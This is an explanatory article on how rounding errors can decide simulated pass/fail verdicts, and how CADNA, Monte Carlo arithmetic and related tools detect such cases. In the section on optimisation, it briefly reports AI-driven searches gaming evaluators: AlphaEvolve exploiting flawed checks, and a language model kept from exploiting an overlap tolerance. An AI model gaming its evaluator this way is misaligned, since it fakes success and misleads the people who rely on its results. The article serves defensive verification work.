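# Stochastic arithmetic and higher-precision re-execution for detecting outcomes that depend on rounding

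## How rounding can decide whether a plan succeeds

Engineers usually test a plan or a control policy in a simulator before using it on real equipment. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, while a policy is a rule, often a neural network, that picks each action from the current state. The simulator advances a modelled world in short time steps. At the end, a success check compares a measured quantity with a threshold to decide, for example, whether a robot is still upright after twenty seconds or whether a can is inside a basket. Because the computer uses limited-precision arithmetic, almost every operation introduces a small rounding error. These errors are usually far too small to matter, but occasionally they determine the result of the check, and a plan passes only because of how the computer rounded its numbers. Stochastic arithmetic and higher-precision re-execution are two ways to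 look for such cases.

### Floating-point numbers and their errors

A floating-point number represents a value in base-two scientific notation, with a sign, a significand with a fixed number of bits, and an exponent. Simulators mostly use two IEEE 754 formats. Single precision (binary32) has 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits, and double precision (binary64) has 53, or about sixteen digits.

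A real number that needs more bits than the format provides falls between two representable neighbours. Rounding to nearest, the usual rule, picks the closer one, so the error is at most half the gap between them (Lafage, 2020, *Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"*). The gap widens as numbers get larger, so relative error is the useful measure. The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation: 2^-24 in binary32, about 6 × 10^-8, and 2^-53 in binary64, about 1.1 × 10^-16. Even 0.1 has no finite binary expansion. In binary64, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test of whether the sum equals 0.3 returns false.

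For a single operation, errors of this size are harmless. They start to matter through absorption and cancellation.

Absorption is the loss of a small number when the computer adds it to a much larger one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in binary32 and 1 in binary64. The next binary32 number after 2^24 is 2^24 + 2, so the added 1 rounds away. Subtracting first gives 1 in both formats. Because the order of operations changes results, a parallel processor that adds the terms of a long sum in varying order can return varying totals. Absorption can also stop a simulation clock. A binary32 clock that advances by 4 milliseconds per step stops permanently at 131,072 seconds, about 36 hours in, because from there on 4 milliseconds is less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers.

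Cancellation happens when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers that already carry rounding errors. Lafage gives an example in three-digit decimal arithmetic. The exact value of 3.34² − 3.33² is 0.0667. The squares are 11.1556 and 11.0889, which round to 11.2 and 11.1, and their difference is 0.1, about 50% too large. The subtraction is exact, so all of the error comes from rounding the squares. Rewriting the expression as (3.34 − 3.33) × (3.34 + 3.33) avoids the problem, but no such rewriting is guaranteed to exist for many of the determinants that geometry code uses. Cancellation is very common in simulators because the overlap between two bodies is a difference between nearly equal positions.

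How much rounding affects a result depends on the problem as well as the format. *Verificarlo* (Chatelain, 2026), a set of course slides on the checking tool of the same name, solves two linear equations in two unknowns whose exact solution is 2 and −2. The system's condition number, the factor by which it can magnify relative errors, is about 2.5 × 10^8, so roughly 28 bits of precision can be lost. Binary32 has only 24 bits, and the answer computed in it is 1.5 and −1.5. The binary64 answer is correct to about eight digits.

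### From a small error to a different verdict

A rounding error can change whether a plan succeeds, either by growing smoothly until it is large enough to matter or by making the program take a different branch.

Smooth growth is easy to quantify. Take a state whose values are of order one, and let a rounding error of size u disturb it. If the simulated dynamics magnify small differences at a steady rate L per second, the disturbance after t seconds is u·e^(Lt). Setting this equal to a size d that would matter, and taking logarithms, gives

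t = ln(d/u) / L.

The natural unit here is the time constant 1/L, in which a difference grows by a factor of about 2.7. For d = 0.01, a centimetre if the state is in metres, the formula gives:

| Significant bits | Unit roundoff | Time constants until the error reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (binary32) | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 12 |
| 53 (binary64) | 1.1 × 10^-16 | 32 |
| 113 (quadruple precision) | 9.6 × 10^-35 | 74 |

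Moving from binary32 to binary64 makes the arithmetic about 500 million times finer, but divergence takes only 2.7 times longer to appear. Each extra bit of precision delays divergence by ln 2, or about 0.69, of a time constant but does not prevent it.

The formula is slightly optimistic because it tracks a single error, while a simulator introduces new ones at every step. If L is 1 per second and the step is 4 milliseconds, errors that all have the same sign add up to about 250 times the effect of the first, which makes the predicted time about 5.5 time constants earlier. If the signs are random, it is about 2.4 time constants earlier. In both cases, the gap between binary32 and binary64 remains twenty time constants.

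Muller's sequence, a standard example that Chatelain also uses, is a small example of the same process. It tends to 6 in exact arithmetic but to 100 in every finite precision, because each iteration magnifies a rounding error relative to the true solution by about 100/6. By the formula, an error of one unit roundoff dominates after about 6 iterations in binary32, 13 in binary64 and 28 with 113 bits. A user working in high precision would see convincing convergence to 6 if they stopped early and to 100 if they continued.

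L is not always positive in real simulators. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured the growth rate for a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot and then runs forward on its own predictions. Singh started two copies from almost identical internal states, gave them the same joint commands, and recorded how fast the gap between them changed. The published model had a rate of +0.70 per second. At that rate, a binary32 rounding error takes about 17 seconds to reach one percent, and a binary64 error about 46. Policy training in this system uses simulated runs of only 2 seconds, over which an error grows about fourfold, so smooth growth of rounding error is not a concern there. Versions that Singh retrained on eight or more of their own predicted steps had negative rates, which means small errors die out. If L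 stays positive over long runs, the dynamics are chaotic, and rounding can affect longer episodes in any floating-point format.

Programs often branch on comparisons, such as whether two bodies touch, whether the episode has ended, or whether a speed is below the limit for "at rest". If a difference in the last bit changes which branch the program takes, it becomes a difference of ordinary size in a single step. Suppose a loop starts a clock at zero, adds 0.1 each time round, and runs as long as the clock is less than 1. In binary32, ten additions give 1.0000001, and the loop stops after ten steps. In binary64, they give 0.9999999999999999, and the loop runs an eleventh time. The policy gets one more action, which may tip the object over. Here the higher-precision run departs from the ten steps the programmer intended, so a higher-precision result is not automatically correct.

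In robotics, contact tests are the most worrying branches because touching and not touching lead to very different forces. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced failed episodes to a fixed threshold of 2^-23 in a triangle test of the PhysX physics engine. The threshold created a false contact that threw correctly placed objects out of their containers.

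### Margins, flips and two kinds of suspect success

A rounding-dependent outcome is a pass or fail verdict that changes when only the rounding or the precision of the arithmetic changes. A flip is a rerun whose verdict differs from the original run's. The margin is the distance between a run's measured result and the threshold that separates success from failure. If a can has to come to rest within 5 cm of a mark and stops 4.9 cm away, the margin is 1 mm. Rounding that shifts the final position by less than 1 mm cannot change the verdict.

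It is hard to know how far rounding can shift the result. A wide margin protects well against error that grows smoothly over a short run, but much less against a branch that rounding can change. For example, a can that lands 20 cm inside the limit may have got there through a single contact test whose result rounding could have reversed.

Optimised solutions tend to have thin margins, because the optimum often sits right on a constraint. One example is the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Good packings have circles that touch, and whether touching circles overlap depends on the last few digits. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists the overlap tolerances of different automated search systems, which are 10^-6 in one, 10^-7 in another and zero in a third. The system with the 10^-7 tolerance reports its record both with that tolerance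 and with none. Shrinking the radii very slightly makes a packing with such tiny overlaps valid and barely lowers its score.

The circle packing is a merely fragile plan. Its success is real, or nearly so, but any tiny disturbance would undo it. The same is true when a robot leaves a cup balanced on the edge of a table. The cup might well stay put in exact arithmetic, but a draught would knock it off, and a rounding error might too. If the outcome flips when the rounding changes, the plan is weak, and the remedy is a plan with more margin.

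Some plans succeed only because of a numerical fault and would fail if the simulator's equations were solved exactly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and designs by computer, describes an example from 1997. Robert Feldt was evolving control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low mechanical stress. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the program recorded it as zero. The controller would have wrecked the aircraft, and adding margin to the plan could not fix that. The fault has to be fixed in the simulator, and the recorded success is not evidence that the plan works.

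Counting how often the outcome flips is not enough to tell a fragile plan from one that relies on a simulator error. A fragile plan's outcome can flip in half of its reruns even when the simulator is working perfectly. The outcome of Feldt's controller might never flip under perturbed rounding, because a force that overflows by a wide margin still overflows when its last bit changes. Rerunning it in a format with a larger range could reveal the overflow.

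### Why optimisation makes the problem worse

If a person writes one plan and tests it once, a numerical fault can help that plan only by luck. An optimiser tests thousands or millions of candidates and keeps the one with the best score, so it is more likely to select a plan that benefited from a fault.

Suppose N candidates are equally good, and each computed score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The candidate with the highest score has an expected error of about 3.2σ among a thousand candidates and 4.9σ among a million, growing roughly as σ√(2 ln N). This matters little for ordinary rounding, because five times a tiny error is still tiny. Rare large errors are the bigger danger. If one candidate in a million triggers a fault that gives it a perfect score, a single random test will almost never find it, but a search over a million independent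 candidates has a 63% chance of finding one and will then select it. Searches that build on earlier winners can do even worse, because they keep sampling near anything that scored well.

People who run such searches have learned to expect this. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In this system, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. They describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluator's checks, such as testing a condition like positivity only at discrete points. On some problems they also took precautions against rounding. Floating-point arithmetic can't reliably decide whether a point lies exactly on a line, so they restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts.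 On another problem they gave a score of minus infinity to any configuration with two points too close together or three points nearly in line. This rule rejects some legitimate configurations along with the doubtful ones.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) credits a zero-tolerance overlap check with keeping its language model from gaming the evaluation. Zero tolerance removes the loophole that a deliberate allowance of 10^-6 creates, but rounding can still affect the check unless it uses exact arithmetic.

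For policies, the most detailed recent evidence comes from the robot-level tests in Singh's audit. Singh trained walking policies entirely inside learned simulators, then ran them in a separate, hand-built physics model of the same robot. A policy from the published simulator earned an imagined return (its total reward inside the simulator) of 2.07 and fell in 10% of the physics episodes. Policies from three rebuilt simulators earned 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and fell in every episode. The falls are stronger evidence than the returns, which are not strictly comparable because the rebuilt simulators lacked the published one's penalty for uncertain predictions. The recorded data behind the rebuilt simulators contained no falls, and at most 0.2% of the episodes imagined in those simulators ended in one. Training had also moved the policies into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the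 training data than those of the original work's own policy, where the simulators' errors favoured the policies.

These were modelling errors rather than rounding errors. The network had learned the wrong physics for those states, and evaluating it in binary64 would only have computed the same wrong physics more precisely. The audit also covers only one robot with one gait, and a physics model that Singh built. It is relevant here because the selection mechanism works the same way whatever the source of the error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes similar cases caused by coarse time steps. In Karl Sims's experiments, simulated swimmers gained free energy by twitching small body parts faster than the integration method could follow. More precise arithmetic would not have prevented this either, because the error came from the size of the time step. But if rounding turns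 failures into passes in some region, there is no reason to expect an optimiser to avoid that region, so a success from a long search deserves more suspicion than one from a single attempt.

Two kinds of checks test whether a success depends on rounding. Stochastic arithmetic repeats the computation with randomly perturbed rounding and records how much the results vary and whether the outcome changes between success and failure. Higher-precision checks either repeat the computation in binary64 or arbitrary precision, or carry more precise values alongside the original ones, and then compare the more precise results with the originals.

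## Three randomly rounded copies run in step: CESTAC and CADNA

In 1974 La Porte and Vignes proposed testing for rounding error by repeating a calculation several times with different rounding and trusting only the digits on which the results agree. They called the method CESTAC, a French acronym for the stochastic control and estimation of rounding errors. Its main implementation today is CADNA (Control of Accuracy and Debugging for Numerical Applications), a library for Fortran, C and C++. CADNA runs three copies of the calculation side by side and has its own rules for zero and for comparisons. Its developers call this combination discrete stochastic arithmetic (DSA).

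### From three copies to a digit count

CESTAC replaces rounding to nearest with random directed rounding. If the exact result of an operation fits the format, the computer keeps it. If the result falls between two neighbouring representable numbers, the computer picks the upper or lower one with equal probability, regardless of which is closer.

To use CADNA, a programmer changes the type of each floating-point variable to a stochastic type, which holds three values and an integer for their estimated accuracy. The program then does each addition three times, once for each copy. According to *Verificarlo: checking floating point accuracy through Monte Carlo Arithmetic* (Denis, de Oliveira Castro and Petit, 2015), copies one and two each pick a random rounding direction for every operation, and copy three uses the opposite direction to copy two, so the three copies can never all round the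 same way.

CADNA takes the mean of the three values as the result and measures their spread by the sample standard deviation, s. If the values are draws from a normal distribution centred on the true result, Student's t distribution gives a 95% confidence interval for that result: the mean plus or minus τs/√N. Here N is the number of copies, and τ is 4.303 when N = 3. Dividing the half-width of the interval by the mean gives a relative error, and minus its logarithm is the number of reliable decimal digits:

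C = log10( √N · |mean| / (τ · s) ).

(Jézéquel and Chesneaux (2008), in *CADNA*, print τ as 4.4303, apparently a slip. It would change C by about a hundredth of a digit.)

Jézéquel's lecture slides, *Numerical validation using stochastic arithmetic*, give the sample values 3.141355, 3.143689 and 3.142579. Their mean is 3.142541, and the differences from it are −0.001186, +0.001148 and +0.000038. The squares of these differences add up to 2.73 × 10^-6. Dividing by N − 1 = 2 and taking the square root gives s = 0.001168. The numerator of the fraction is then 1.732 × 3.142541 = 5.443 and the denominator is 4.303 × 0.001168 = 0.005025, so the ratio is about 1,083. Its logarithm is 3.03, so CADNA would print three digits, 3.14, and drop the rest as noise.

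Using more than three copies improves the estimate only with √N, so one more digit takes a hundred times as many copies, and Jézéquel argues that a larger sample would mostly expose the limits of the model. According to the slides, if the normal model holds, three copies give a 0.054% chance of overstating the accuracy by a digit or more and a 29% chance of understating it by that much.

### Computational zeros and stochastic comparisons

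CADNA treats a value as a computational zero, which it prints as @.0, if all three copies are exactly 0 or if C ≤ 0. C falls to zero or below when the spread is large compared with the mean. The confidence interval then contains zero, so rounding noise makes the value indistinguishable from zero.

The earlier example of cancellation in three-digit decimal arithmetic, 3.34² − 3.33², can produce a computational zero. The first square is 11.1556, which rounds to 11.1 or 11.2, and the second is 11.0889, which rounds to 11.0 or 11.1. Suppose copy one rounds both up, copy two rounds the first up and the second down, and copy three rounds the first down and the second up. The three differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so C is about −0.4 and the result is classed as a computational zero. This is reasonable, because the usual answer of 0.1 is far from the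 exact difference of 0.0667.

Two stochastic numbers X and Y are equal if X − Y is a computational zero. X is strictly greater than Y if its mean is larger and the difference is not a computational zero. X is greater than or equal to Y if its mean is at least as large or if the two count as equal. This equality is not transitive. For example, if Y is 2 with only one reliable digit, it can equal both 2.1 and 2.4 even though those two differ from each other.

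Jézéquel's slides show why comparisons need such rules. The equation 0.3x² + 2.1x + 3.675 = 0 has a discriminant of exactly zero and a double root at −3.5. In binary32, rounding to nearest gives a discriminant of −3.8 × 10^-6, so a program that branches on its sign reports two complex roots. Rounding upwards gives +3.8 × 10^-6 and two distinct real roots. Rounding downwards gives zero and the correct double root. If the three copies show that the discriminant is only rounding error, CADNA's comparison treats it as equal to zero, and the program returns the double root.

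CADNA also counts suspicious operations during the run and prints the totals at the end:

| Report | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unstable branching | The two sides of a comparison differ only by noise |
| Unstable cancellation | An addition or subtraction loses more than four digits (the default limit) |
| Unstable multiplication | Neither factor has a reliable digit |
| Unstable division | The divisor has no reliable digit |
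| Unstable power | One operand of a power has no reliable digit |
| Unstable mathematical function | The argument of a logarithm, square root or exponential has no reliable digit |
| Unstable intrinsic function | Floor or ceiling gives the copies different integers, or an absolute value receives copies of opposite sign |

The programmer can then use an ordinary debugger to find the statements responsible. The number of digits printed is also informative; in Jézéquel's printout of Muller's sequence, it falls from fourteen at the third term to none at the fourteenth.

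### One branch for all three copies

CADNA gives each comparison a single result, and all three copies follow it. For a simulator, this is the most important difference between CADNA and a set of separate runs.

Suppose a physics engine applies a contact force if the gap between a can and the rim of a basket is less than zero, and the computed gap is pure rounding noise. In separate randomly rounded runs, the can bounces off the rim when the gap comes out slightly negative and drops past it otherwise, so the verdict may flip between runs. CADNA treats the gap as a computational zero, so "less than zero" is false for all three copies and the can drops past the rim in each. The final positions may then agree to ten digits, and the only sign that the run could have gone differently is an unstable branch reported at the end.

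The digit count after an unstable branch therefore applies to only one path through the program and does not measure the risk that different rounding would have led to another. The original run may even have taken a different path from the CADNA run. If the gap came out as −10^-17 in ordinary arithmetic, the original program registered a contact that the CADNA run skipped. If the test had used "less than or equal to", all three copies would have registered the contact. Anyone using CADNA to check a recorded success should first confirm that the CADNA run also succeeds, and then look at the unstable branches.

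False alarms are common because both sides of many unstable branches lead to nearly the same state. For example, a contact force that grows from zero as the bodies start to overlap hardly differs between a gap of −10^-17 and one of +10^-17. CADNA reports this branch the same way as one that sends the can across the room. To tell them apart, the user has to force the other branch or rerun the program with separately perturbed copies. CADNA can also underestimate the number of reliable digits. In a test by Denis and colleagues with an unstable branch, it found none in a result that was fairly accurate.

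The success check at the end is also a comparison, and CADNA flags it as unstable if the margin is no more than τs/√3, or 2.48 times the standard deviation s. The can in the earlier example stops 1 mm inside its limit, so CADNA flags its check if s is 0.40 mm or more.

Converting a stochastic number to an integer can hide the effect of rounding. The Fortran version of CADNA that Jézéquel and Chesneaux describe does the conversion by truncating the mean of the copies, which discards the information about accuracy. If a simulator uses the integer to select a map cell or one of a policy's discrete actions, the result is the same for all three copies even when rounding could have changed it.

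CADNA also needs the source code of everything it checks. Denis and colleagues could not use it on LAPACK, a large linear algebra library, because they would have had to rewrite the library's variable declarations. A simulator built on a closed physics engine has the same problem. For code that a team can change, the October 2025 release on the CADNA website also handles half precision.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

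CESTAC's formula rests on a simplified model of rounding. Jézéquel and Chesneaux write a computed result R as

R ≈ r + Σ g_i · 2^-p · z_i,

where r is the exact result, p is the number of significant bits, z_i is the random error of the i-th operation, between −1 and 1, and g_i is the influence of that error on the final result. The model leaves out products of two errors. They are negligible unless an operation multiplies noise by noise or divides by noise, and this is why CADNA watches multiplications and divisions. According to Jézéquel's slides, the model also assumes that the errors do not change the sign or exponent of any intermediate result. A noisy contact gap breaks this condition directly.

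CESTAC's formula assumes that the results follow a normal distribution whose mean is the true result. CESTAC derives both assumptions from the model.

The assumption about the mean is wrong for a single operation. As *The Positive Effects of Stochastic Rounding in Numerical Algorithms* (2022) points out, rounding up or down with equal probability gives an average halfway between the two neighbours, wherever the exact value lies. For 11.1556 the average is 11.15, and for 11.0889 it is 11.05. An unlimited number of copies of 3.34² − 3.33² would therefore average 0.1 instead of the exact 0.0667. Over many operations these biases may cancel if the exact results fall at scattered positions between their neighbours, but nothing guarantees that they do.

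A normal distribution requires many independent errors of comparable influence. Kahan (2006), the main architect of the IEEE 754 standard, argues in *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation* that one or two rounding errors often dominate the result of a real program. Even when a program solves a huge linear system, with millions of roundings, most of the error often comes from two roundings in the first pass of elimination. The results then take only a few distinct values, and three samples give very little information about the possible error.

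Other critics reached similar conclusions. Denis and colleagues report that Chatelin found in 1988 that the confidence of a CESTAC estimate cannot exceed 5% under conditions often met in practice. Parker, who developed Monte Carlo arithmetic, showed that the results are not always normally distributed and that their mean can miss the true value. Denis and colleagues also repeated a 1996 test by Kahan, which evaluates one function through two algebraically equivalent formulas at 300 inputs within about 3 × 10^-14 of each other and plots the difference between the two results. If rounding errors were independent and random, the plot would be a formless cloud, but it shows regular stripes both in ordinary binary64 and with CADNA.

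Chesneaux and Vignes replied, also in 1988, by arguing that the method is robust and estimates the number of digits correctly with 95% probability even when the assumptions fail. This can hold for many programs, and CESTAC's long use on real codes gives the claim some support. But it does not hold in general. Kahan found a small system of equations for which the estimate is wrong one time in sixteen, slightly more often than the 5% the claim allows, and when it is wrong, it is off by a factor of tens of thousands.

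### Kahan's ProSolveur case

ProSolveur was a program from 1987, written by Stephan Popovitch, that solved small systems of equations on an IBM PC. It did each calculation three times with random directed rounding and displayed only the digits that it estimated to be correct. Kahan gave it the equations

Ax + By = 0 and Bx + Cy = 3,

with A = 4,194,304, B = 4,194,303 and C = 4,194,302. The exact solution is x = 12,582,909 and y = −12,582,912. The system is very sensitive to rounding because its determinant, AC − B², is only −1, while the two products are each about 1.8 × 10^13.

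Kahan entered the same system three times in one session under different variable names. ProSolveur gave x as 1.3 × 10^7 for the first copy and 1.2 × 10^7 for the second, both with a stated uncertainty of 1%. For the third, it gave 12,509,611 with no uncertainty. All eight digits were supposed to be correct, but the value is 0.58% too small and only its first three digits match the exact solution.

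Kahan traces the failure to the elimination step, which computes C − B·(B/A). The division and the multiplication each introduce one rounding error. The subtraction then cancels almost everything and leaves a very rough value of −1/A, on which the whole answer depends. Each operation can round only up or down, so all three samples round a given operation in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, and do so for both operations with probability 1/16. When that happens, the three results agree, s is almost zero, and ProSolveur reports an error too small to estimate, below 0.00001%. Kahan puts the true error at about 57,000 times that size. If the errors had been normally distributed, the probability of such a miss would have been below 10^-70000.

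(Typing these numbers into a modern program will not reproduce the failure. A is 2^22, so both steps come out exact in binary64 and elimination gives the right answer. The case matters for its pattern, in which two roundings decide everything.)

A miss rate of 1/16 would be serious for a team that uses the check to filter an optimiser's output. If the optimiser finds many rounding-dependent successes of this kind, about 6% of them will pass a single check.

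### Does CADNA's rule fix it?

Vignes accepted the criticism of ProSolveur, which used an asynchronous version of CESTAC. That version runs each calculation to its end and compares only the final results, so it does not check along the way whether the model still holds. CADNA is synchronous, meaning that the three copies advance together, so it can test every multiplication, division and comparison as it happens and warn the user when the model's assumptions fail. Vignes maintained that CADNA therefore does not fail on the examples that make ProSolveur fail.

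CADNA's rule for choosing rounding directions reduces the probability of the exact event Kahan described from 1/16 to zero. Copy three always rounds the opposite way from copy two, so the three copies cannot all make the same pair of roundings.

But the three *results* can still agree, because two opposite changes can cancel. The squares example shows how. If copy two rounds both squares up, it gets 11.2 − 11.1 = 0.1. Copy three then has to round both down, and it gets 11.1 − 11.0, which is also 0.1. Counting the cases gives:

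| Copy two's roundings | Copy two's result | Copy three's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First up, second down | 0.2 | 0 |
| First down, second up | 0 | 0.2 |

Copies two and three agree in half of the cases, and copy one, which rounds independently, also gets 0.1 half the time. All three agree on 0.1 with probability 1/4, and CADNA would then report full accuracy for a result that is 50% too large. With three fully independent copies, the probability of agreement would be 5/32, so the rule makes a miss more likely in this example. The cancellation report does not help either, because it is triggered by a loss of digits, and here the difference appears more accurate than the squares. In the other three quarters of cases, C is negative and CADNA correctly reports a computational zero.

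Kahan's elimination step can fail in the same way. When B/A is just below 1, rounding the quotient up and the product down can give the same result as rounding the quotient down and the product up. CADNA's rule protects fully only when the two errors affect the result differently enough that opposite roundings do not cancel.

The squares example shows that Jézéquel and Chesneaux's claim that a program runs without any numerical problem if CADNA detects no anomaly is too strong. Denis and colleagues also found a practical counterexample, a program that maintains a counter, for which CADNA reported reliable digits in a result that was pure noise.

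Repeating the check is an easy way to reduce the chance of missing a problem. If each run misses it with probability 1/4, five runs with fresh random choices all miss it with probability 1/1024. The user has to change the random generator's seed for each run, because the version of CADNA that Jézéquel and Chesneaux describe always starts from the same default seed.

Kahan preferred to rerun suspect parts of a program with every operation rounded up, then with every operation rounded down, and compare the results. Kahan presents this as a good way to confirm or allay a suspicion, not as a proof. It would miss the squares example, since both reruns give 0.1. Kahan also warns that any change of rounding can break library functions written for rounding to nearest, such as those that compute powers. A checker should therefore leave the rounding in trusted libraries unchanged, or the check itself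 may cause the failures it finds.

### How much confidence the digit count deserves

Even when the normal model holds, CADNA's 95% applies only to the mean of the three copies. An engineer usually wants to know about the ordinary run that recorded the success, and that run's result is a different number with a larger error than the mean.

Sohier, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2018) show the difference in *Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Arithmetic*, using the earlier pair of highly sensitive linear equations. They solved it 10,000 times with random perturbations and applied CESTAC's formula to the whole sample. The formula gave 34.2 reliable bits, but the mean agreed with the exact answer to only 31.0 bits, and the ordinary binary64 result to only 28.8. As the sample grows, the formula's estimate grows without limit, while the accuracy of the ordinary result doesn't change. With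 only three samples, the formula underestimated slightly, giving 27.5 bits when the mean of those three was correct to 28.5.

They then applied CADNA's estimate to a single result instead of the mean, and found that the result agrees with the reference value to the stated number of digits with a probability of only 30.8%, at a confidence level of 95%. The probability is this low because three samples give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. At 95% confidence, the true standard deviation could be as much as 6.3 times the measured s. In that case, CADNA's interval, which extends 2.48s on each side, covers only 0.39 true standard deviations on each side. A normal variable falls that close to its mean about 31% of the time.

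The remedy is to drop one more decimal digit, which makes the interval ten times wider and raises the probability to over 99%. This stricter rule requires the margin to be at least 24.8 times s. For the can with a margin of 1 mm, s may therefore be no more than 0.04 mm, whereas CADNA's built-in comparison accepts any s below 0.40 mm. Anyone who relies on CADNA to confirm a narrow success should apply the stricter limit by hand. That limit still assumes normally distributed results and covers only the branches that the three copies took.

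### Choosing precisions with PROMISE

CADNA now also helps programmers decide how much precision a program needs. *Floating-point autotuning with customized precisions* (Chen, Jézéquel and Hilaire, 2026) describes a new version of PROMISE, a tool that lowers the precision of individual variables as long as the results keep a requested number of correct digits. PROMISE compares each reduced-precision version of the program with a CADNA run, rather than with the all-binary64 run that similar tools usually use, because a binary64 result may itself contain rounding errors. For example, in a test program that trains a small neural network, the error gradients have at most six correct digits even in binary64, so a request for eight would be meaningless.

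The tests covered four programs from a standard benchmark suite and two solvers for linear systems, with requested accuracies of one to ten digits. On average, 43% of the variables could use 32 bits or fewer, and 28% could use 16 or fewer. The result most relevant to simulated plans comes from a particle filter, which tracks an object by repeatedly keeping likely guesses and discarding unlikely ones. Chen and colleagues found that the filter needed precision mainly for these decisions, because a small error in the accumulated probabilities can change which guesses survive and therefore how the tracking continues.

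PROMISE checks the digits of chosen outputs on the test run's inputs. A simulator that passes at reduced precision from one starting state may still take a different branch when started from another, so a team that tunes its simulator this way needs to check again for outcomes that depend on rounding.

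## Whole runs with random perturbations: Monte Carlo arithmetic, Verificarlo and Verrou

CADNA moves its three copies along a single path through the program, so it can't show what the program would have done with different rounding. Monte Carlo arithmetic (MCA), published by Parker in 1997, repeats the whole program instead. Each run gets fresh random noise, takes its own branches and produces its own result, so a contact that rounding can reverse may show up directly as a difference between runs. Two open-source tools apply the method to existing code. Verificarlo adds the noise when it compiles a program, and Verrou adds it to a program that is already compiled.

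### Noise of a chosen size

MCA perturbs a number x with the function

inexact(x) = x + 2^(e−t) · ξ.

Here e is the exponent of x, so 2^(e−1) ≤ |x| < 2^e, and ξ is drawn uniformly at random between −1/2 and 1/2. The virtual precision, t, sets the size of the noise, which doubles each time t is lowered by one. Numbers with t significant bits and exponent e are 2^(e−t) apart, so the noise covers half a gap on either side of x. Setting t to 53 gives noise the size of binary64 rounding errors, and setting it to 24 does the same for binary32.

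The noise can be added to the result of each operation, to its inputs, or to both. With output noise, which the MCA literature calls random rounding, the program computes a result in extra precision, adds the noise and then rounds to the working format. This detects rounding and absorption. *Verificarlo, Verrou, Interflop* (Petit, Oliveira and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of adding 10.4 to 13,631,488 in binary32, where neighbouring numbers of this size are 1 apart. The exact sum is 13,631,498.4. Ordinary arithmetic returns 13,631,498 every time, while three runs with output noise end in 498, 499 and 498. The variation in the last digit shows that the addition rounded off part of the exact sum.

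The same noise has no effect on 9,633,812 − 9,633,792, because the result, 20, fits the format exactly. But if both numbers had already been rounded to the nearest integer, the true difference could be anything from 19 to 21. Input noise, also called precision bounding, detects this kind of cancellation because it perturbs the two numbers before the subtraction. Petit and colleagues got 19.98, 20.06 and 19.88 in three runs. Full MCA combines input and output noise.

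Output noise detects cancellation when the inputs come from earlier operations in the same run, because those inputs already carry noise. It misses cancellation only between numbers that enter the program as data, such as a starting position or a mass. Whether such numbers are exact depends on what they represent. If 9,633,812 and 9,633,792 are counts of motor steps, their difference of 20 is correct and input noise raises a false alarm. If they are measured positions, the variation caused by input noise is realistic. Frechtling and Leong (2013), in *MCALIB*, an MCA library for C programs, point out that the software can't distinguish exact values from inexact ones, so the developer has to specify which values are exact.

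Output noise is the better starting point for testing a recorded success, because it imitates errors that another compiler or processor could plausibly have introduced. Input noise also disturbs values that every real machine would read identically.

### Measuring the scatter

Parker measures the number of significant bits in a set of runs by

s = −log2 |σ/μ|,

where μ is the mean of the results and σ is their standard deviation. Petit and colleagues solved the earlier pair of highly sensitive equations 1,000 times with binary64-sized noise. The first unknown, which is exactly 2, had a mean of 1.9999999992 and a standard deviation of 8.4 × 10^-9. Dividing the second by the first gives 4.2 × 10^-9, so s is about 27.8 bits. With binary32-sized noise, s was zero.

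Parker's measure describes the scatter of individual runs, so it converges as the number of runs increases, unlike CESTAC's digit count. If the results are normally distributed, a single run falls within σ of the mean only 68% of the time. Petit and colleagues therefore subtract 1.37 bits from s, which allows for 2.58σ and gives a count that holds with 99% probability. For the can that stops 1 mm inside its limit, σ would have to be below 0.39 mm, and lower still if it is estimated from only a few runs.

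Because s is a relative measure, it can be misleading when the mean is close to zero. A can that lands within a micrometre of the origin in every run may have no significant bits in its position, although the scatter is far too small to matter. For a pass or fail verdict, it is safer to compare σ with the margin and count how often the verdict flips.

The virtual precision can also serve as a stress test. Frechtling and Leong run a program at a range of values of t and calculate the bits lost, K = t − s. While the program behaves well, the result loses one bit for each bit removed from t, so K stays constant. In the example of the two equations, K is about 25. They take the point below which K stops being constant as the minimum precision the program needs. If a success recorded in binary64 still holds at t = 43, it tolerates errors about a thousand times larger than those of binary64. If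 the outcome changes only at t = 30, its tolerance to error is limited, but the change is weak evidence that binary64 rounding decided the original outcome.

### Three random rounding rules

When t equals the precision of the format, output noise produces stochastic rounding. Suppose an exact result lies a fraction f of the way from its lower neighbour to its upper one. The noise shifts it by a fraction ξ of the gap, at most half in either direction. Rounding to nearest then gives the upper neighbour if f + ξ is greater than 1/2, which happens with probability f. The sum 13,631,498.4 therefore rounds up 40% of the time, and the average of the rounded results over many runs approaches the exact value.

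*Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing neural networks, introduced a third rule, up-down rounding. It rounds to nearest as usual and then moves the result to the next floating-point number up or down. It is usually faster than stochastic rounding because it doesn't require calculating how far the exact result was from each neighbour.

| Rule | What it does to each result | Average over many runs | Effect on exact results |
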